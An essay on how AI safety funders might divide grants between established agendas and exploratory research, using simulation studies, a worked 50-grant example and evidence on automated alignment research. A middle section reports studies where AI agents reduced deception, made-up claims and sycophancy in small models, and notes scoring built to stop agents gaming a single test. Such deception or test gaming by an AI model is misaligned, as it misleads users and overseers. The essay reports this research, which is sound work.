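Ambition can spread scientists across different methods without a planner. Suppose ten scientists want to make the same discovery. Method A has a 60% chance of success and method B a 30% chance, however many people use them. If all ten choose A, each has a 6% chance of being the one who succeeds, but a scientist who was the only one to switch to B would have a 30% chance. Researchers who need grants have less freedom to switch, since they must also please a funder. The AI safety researcher Dan Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition".

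Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated the problem in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). Each square of a grid represented one approach to a topic, and its height represented how important its findings would be. Most of the grid was flat, with two hills. "Followers" preferred approaches that had already worked for others, while "mavericks" avoided approaches that others had tried. Mavericks made much more progress than followers, and adding a few mavericks to a population of followers improved the group's results.

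In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson found errors in this work, which advocates of unconventional research could easily cite in their favour. The program did not apply the followers' rule as the paper described it, which made followers look worse than they should have. The results also gave no reason to mix the two types, because a population of only mavericks did better than a mixed one. They also showed that seeking untried approaches is not always the best strategy, and that in complicated landscapes scientists may gain little by learning from each other.

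Shahar Avin added a funding body to the landscape model in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019). Its reviewers could judge only proposals close to existing work. On large landscapes, schemes that chose some projects at random did significantly better than peer review. That advantage depends on the landscape's size and on reviewers' limited ability to judge unfamiliar proposals. NIH reviewers seem to know something useful about ordinary proposals. If experts also know something useful about unfamiliar ones, a lottery would ignore that knowledge.

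In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), Adrian Currie argues that a field's incentives should suit its problems, and that science today does too little to reward creativity. Currie thinks research on threats to human survival needs creativity more than most research does, because the threats are complex and hard to study with the usual methods.

These arguments give a funder reason to support some exploration, but they don't establish how much. Unlike alignment researchers, the simulated scientists find out how good an approach is as soon as they try it.

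### An example with 50 grants

Kitcher's reasoning can produce a number if a funder is willing to guess the inputs. Suppose a funder has 50 grants of equal size. If it gives n of them to established agendas, their chance of solving the problem is

0.4 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

If it gives m grants to exploration, the chance of success there is

0.2 × (1 − e^(−m/5))

Established work has at most a 40% chance of success, and exploration has at most 20%. The 20 and the 5 set how quickly extra grants stop helping. The example also treats the two successes as mutually exclusive, so the funder can add their chances together. They would be mutually exclusive if established methods could solve some versions of the problem and only a new idea could solve others.

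The total is highest when one more grant would add the same amount on either side:

0.02 × e^(−n/20) = 0.04 × e^(−m/5)

Since n is 50 − m, the solution is m ≈ 12.8, or about 13 exploratory grants and 37 established ones. This split gives a 52% chance of success, compared with 37% if all 50 grants go to established agendas. If exploration's ceiling is only 0.05, the solution falls to about 7 exploratory grants and the chance of success is 39%.

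All these inputs are invented. Changing them one at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Exploratory grants |
|---|---|
| No change | 13 |
| Exploration's ceiling is 0.05 instead of 0.2 | 7 |
| The ceiling for established work is 0.8 instead of 0.4 | 10 |
| Returns to exploration diminish more slowly (20 instead of 5) | 18 |
| The two successes are independent | 12 |

The ceiling on exploration and the speed at which its returns diminish make the most difference, and they are also the hardest to estimate. But a funder who gets the number of exploratory grants slightly wrong loses little. Making 13 when 7 would be best lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point, and making 7 when 13 would be best lowers it by about two. In the original example, making none would lower it by 15 points.

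A small funder should apply this reasoning to the whole field rather than to its own budget. If other funders pay for 40 grants for established agendas and no exploratory ones, a new funder with ten grants to give should use all ten for exploration, or about seven under the lower ceiling.

### The case for concentration

The formulas assume that the first grant to any kind of work helps most, which is wrong for research that needs a minimum budget. If training the model for a test costs $5 million, ten teams with $1 million each will learn less than one team with $10 million. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. It has approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned.

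Funders may also have little time. Coefficient Giving thinks that AI capable of transforming society could arrive within a few years. In a landscape review for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens judges that much current safety work is most useful if such AI is more than 15 years away, and cites forecasts that give it a 25–75% chance of arriving within five to ten years. An unusual idea can take years to develop, and highly novel papers gain their citation advantage only from the fourth year. If half of the exploratory successes would come too late, the ceiling in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the best number of exploratory grants falls from 13 to 10. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for exploration, but remove it only if nearly all new ideas would come too late.

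Newcomers also need experienced people's time. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, and about 600 applicants reached a late stage of selection for its experimental projects in summer 2026. Funders are short of time too. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its impact, and assessing 100 grants of $100,000 takes far more staff time than assessing one grant of $10 million.

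Ambitious work can occupy talented people who would have achieved more elsewhere. In reply to Braun, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks had probably been bad for AI safety overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. Shlegeris works on a competing agenda, and others would disagree. But even if this example is wrong, the loss of other work is real, and grant evaluators seldom count it. Shlegeris was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its own ambitious theory, so he does not object to ambition in general.

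### The case for exploration

The strongest reason to explore is that current methods may not be enough. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was "extremely far from certain" that existing research directions would make superintelligent AI safe. It thought they might fail as systems became more powerful, or rest on confused assumptions. Yet it set a high bar for new agendas, partly because it feared it lacked the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones. That is a fair reason for caution, but a funder that backs only what it can already judge will keep overlooking the same kinds of ideas.

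Agendas are more likely to fail together when they share an assumption. Suppose five agendas each depend on an assumption that has a 30% chance of being false. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five agendas fail for this reason is about 0.2%, but if the agendas share one assumption, it is 30%, however many capable people work on them.

Alignment funders are less independent than their number suggests. Dustin Moskovitz is one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors. He also provides $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn provides the rest. Moskovitz contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn is another of its contributors. Funders also often choose the same recipients. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters of one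 research organisation, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their agreement may just mean that the organisation is good, but it is weaker evidence of that if the funders rely on the same advisers.

Their wealth may also rise and fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their money tied to AI, as do the OpenAI Foundation and donors who work at AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next large increase in donations depended on two companies going public. If AI share prices collapsed, several funders might cut their grants at once. This would affect a researcher on a one-year grant sooner than an organisation with three years of funding.

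Some funders seek more independent judgements by sharing decisions among more people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people each approve fast grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Lightcone Commons lets donors see several evaluators' recommendations and choose whose to follow. It says that few reliable signs distinguish good grants from bad, and that many of the most effective grants are small. Both systems give an unusual proposal more chances to find a supporter. But if the evaluators all know the same people and read the same arguments, 40 of them may provide little more independent judgement than a few would.

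### Automated research on measurable problems

AI systems can now do some alignment research, which changes what a grant to a person can add. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using AI agents to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, made-up claims and agreeing with a user's mistakes.

For each failure, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They could see each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the trained models on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw. The score for each test was

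share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, which was zero if even one test score did not improve. This made it hard to succeed by training for a single test.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130 plus the chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's idea.

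The comparison favored the agents. Each human idea got a single attempt, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved every test without harming the model's general abilities, so the agents faced a weak baseline. Still, their best methods also improved scores on a test they had not trained for and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked, notes that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

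Agents that started from a researcher's idea also did no better than agents that chose their own direction, and trying a wider range of ideas was not associated with better results. So paying more outsiders to suggest solutions may add little when a failure already has a good test. An outsider who devises a good test for a failure that lacks one may add much more, because agents can start working on that failure immediately.

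Deciding which research is worth doing is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have been only slightly better than guessing, which would give 50%.

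The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about unusual ideas. The 77% also probably overstates how often experts agree about ordinary proposals, because Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers felt strongly about after discussing their disagreements.

Models also have trouble producing good unusual ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with human papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models proposed the topics that researchers went on to study but rarely the specific approaches. In blinded reviews, experts gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Those ideas may well have been worse, but Boudreau and colleagues found that experts also mark down the most novel human proposals, so the reviewers' tastes could explain some of the difference in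 marks.

The best division of money depends on how AI helps. In the 50-grant example, suppose automation makes each established grant four times as productive. Established agendas then reach their ceiling sooner, and the best number of exploratory grants rises from 13 to 23. If automation makes exploratory grants four times as productive as well, the best number is 11. If it instead only raises the ceiling for established work from 0.4 to 0.8, the best number is 10.

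The two August studies best fit the case where AI speeds up established work more than exploration. They suggest that funders should pay for computing and agents where good tests exist, and move some grants for people towards problems without such tests. This inference rests on a few experiments on small models and could soon be out of date, so funders should recheck it every few months rather than fix the split for years.

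### Options for a funder

Funders can act on this evidence without knowing the ideal split. Five options follow from it, with different amounts of support:

| Option | Status |
|---|---|
| A protected share for exploration | Inferred from models of research effort |
| A quality screen, then a lottery | Tested outside alignment, but not for breakthroughs |
| Staged grants | In use, but their effect on results is inferred |
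| Mentoring for newcomers | In use, but its effect on results is inferred |
| Published failures | Inferred |

Exploratory proposals will usually look weaker than established ones when a committee compares them directly. A funder could avoid that comparison by reserving perhaps 15% of its budget for three years for work outside the agendas it already supports. The 15% figure is a judgement, though it lies within the range of the 50-grant example. The funder should define the share by the content of the research, not by who does it. It should also be able to carry unspent money forward, because there may be too few strong proposals. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that when the organisation looked for technical projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready to start.

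An alignment funder with more good proposals than money could choose some of them by lottery. In Germany, projects drawn by lot were about as likely to produce publications as those chosen by a jury, though the comparison was small. One initiative hosted by Manifund received 581 applications in 2026, and reviewers endorsed 91, but the $1 million available went to only 33. A similar round could fund the ten clearest favourites and draw the other 23 from the remaining 81 endorsed proposals, giving each a 28% chance. The 58 proposals not drawn would be a fair comparison group for the 23 that were. From one round, the funder could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between the two groups, but five rounds combined would be enough to detect one of about 0.3. Reviewers would have to remove potentially harmful projects before the draw, because the lottery would be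 as likely to select those as any others.

**Staged grants.** Open Philanthropy offered people with new agendas three- or six-month planning grants to write a fuller proposal, consult advisers and find partners. This limits the loss if an idea goes nowhere. But a few months may be too short for someone who is still learning the field, and HHMI's investigators did well under a lenient first review. Funders might do better to renew a grant if the grantee has answered a question agreed at the start, even if the answer is no. A funder could test the timing of the first review by holding it after six months for half of a group of similar grantees and after 18 months for the other half.

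MATS and the Alignment Project already pair newcomers with specialist mentors, though nobody has shown that this removes the pivot penalty. Mentoring 13 exploratory grantees for an hour a week each would take only about 650 hours a year in total, roughly a third of a full-time job. Funders could pay mentors for those hours. To test whether mentoring helps, they could offer it to a randomly chosen half of the grantees who want it.

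A public account of one failed attempt could save $200,000 if four other people would otherwise each spend $50,000 on the same unworkable idea. Grantees have little reason to write one, and naming failures is awkward for everyone else. Braun planned a list of ambitious safety projects that had not succeeded, to praise the people who took the risk, but dropped it because he was uncomfortable deciding whom to include. A funder could make publication routine by holding back the last 5% of each grant until the grantee submits a short report, whatever the result. The automated researchers already do something similar. Each agent describes its method before training begins and can't change the description afterwards, and its result goes on a forum that the other agents read.
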